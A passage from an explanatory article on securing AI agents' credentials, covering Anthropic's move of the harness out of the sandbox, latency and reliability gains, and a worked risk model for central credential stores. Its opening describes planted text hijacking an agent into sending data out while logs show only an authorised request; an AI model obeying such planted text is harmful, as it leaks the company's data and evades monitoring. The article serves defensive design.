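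Logs are weaker at alerting people to an attack. Anthropic points out that once planted text has caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds some delay. A company that must monitor every computer live may do better with a hosted sandbox, because it runs nothing on the computer that the endpoint software could miss.

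### Why Anthropic's hosted agents became faster

The extra step through a broker adds almost no time. CapSeal added less than a millisecond per request. Anthropic reports that its hosted agents became faster after the redesign that moved credentials out of the sandbox. The median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

That gain came from moving the harness out of the container, not from hiding credentials. In the old design, the harness was inside the container, so the model could not start until the container was ready. Anthropic explains that every session had to copy the code repository, start the process and fetch pending events first, even if it would never run any code. In the new design, the harness calls the model at once and starts a container only when the model requests one.

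Moving the harness out of the container made sessions start sooner, but it did not by itself make the tokens safer. Anthropic could have gotten the same speedup with the tokens still in the sandbox. It could also have left the harness in place and made the tokens safer by putting a credential proxy beside the container.

The measurement also covers only the time to the first output. A session that needs to run code still has to wait for its container later, so a coding task may finish only slightly sooner. But a company that already plans to separate its harness from its sandbox can move the credentials at the same time, probably without slowing its agents.

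Separation improved reliability in Cowork too. The first version ran the agent's loop inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude can now respond when the machine doesn't start and help the user fix the problem.

### When does a central store lower the total risk?

For a given credential, let *s* be the chance in a year that a thief gets it from wherever its owner keeps it, *a* the chance that the agent leaks it, and *c* the chance that a thief gets it from a vendor's central store. If all three are small, we can roughly add them. For the figures below, we assume 700 companies with one credential each, and the invented values *s* = 2%, *a* = 3% and *c* = 1%.

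| Where the credential is | Chance of theft | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's reach | *s* + *a* = 5% | 35 |
| Behind a broker the company runs | *s* = 2% | 14 |
| In a central store, with no other copy | *c* = 1% | 7 |
| In a central store, with a copy at the company | *c* + *s* = 3% | 21 |

A central store is better than leaving the credential within the agent's reach if the risk of a leak from the store is lower than the combined risk of a leak from the company's own servers or through the agent. It is better than a broker the company runs only if the store's risk is lower than that of the company's servers alone. This is likely for a small company with nobody to look after its servers, and less likely for a bank with a large security team. The company also has to delete its other copies of the credential, or it could leak from either the store or the company's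 servers. None of these arrangements changes what a hijacked agent can do with the access it has.

The averages don't show how the losses are spread over time. With separate brokers, about 14 companies lose a credential in a typical year. With a central store, a theft happens in only one year in 100, but if the break-in exposes everything, all 700 companies lose their credentials at once and need new keys in the same week. A larger store is also a more attractive target, so *c* may rise as more customers join. Central revocation, address restrictions and short token lifetimes reduce the damage only if they take effect before the thief has finished.

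We can't estimate the value of *c* from the three incidents, because nobody has counted the stores that had no break-in. Even with a full count, we would need about 150 years of operation without a break-in, or 15 years from each of ten similar vendors, to be 95% confident that a store's yearly risk is below 2%.

Services that issue tokens could provide evidence sooner. Salesforce and GitHub can often tell which application holds a token and where requests come from. Among companies of similar size, they could compare confirmed thefts per 100,000 tokens for tokens held by central brokers and tokens the companies hold themselves. They should also publish how long each stolen token worked and how many customers the largest single theft affected, because one more incident like Drift could reverse that year's result.
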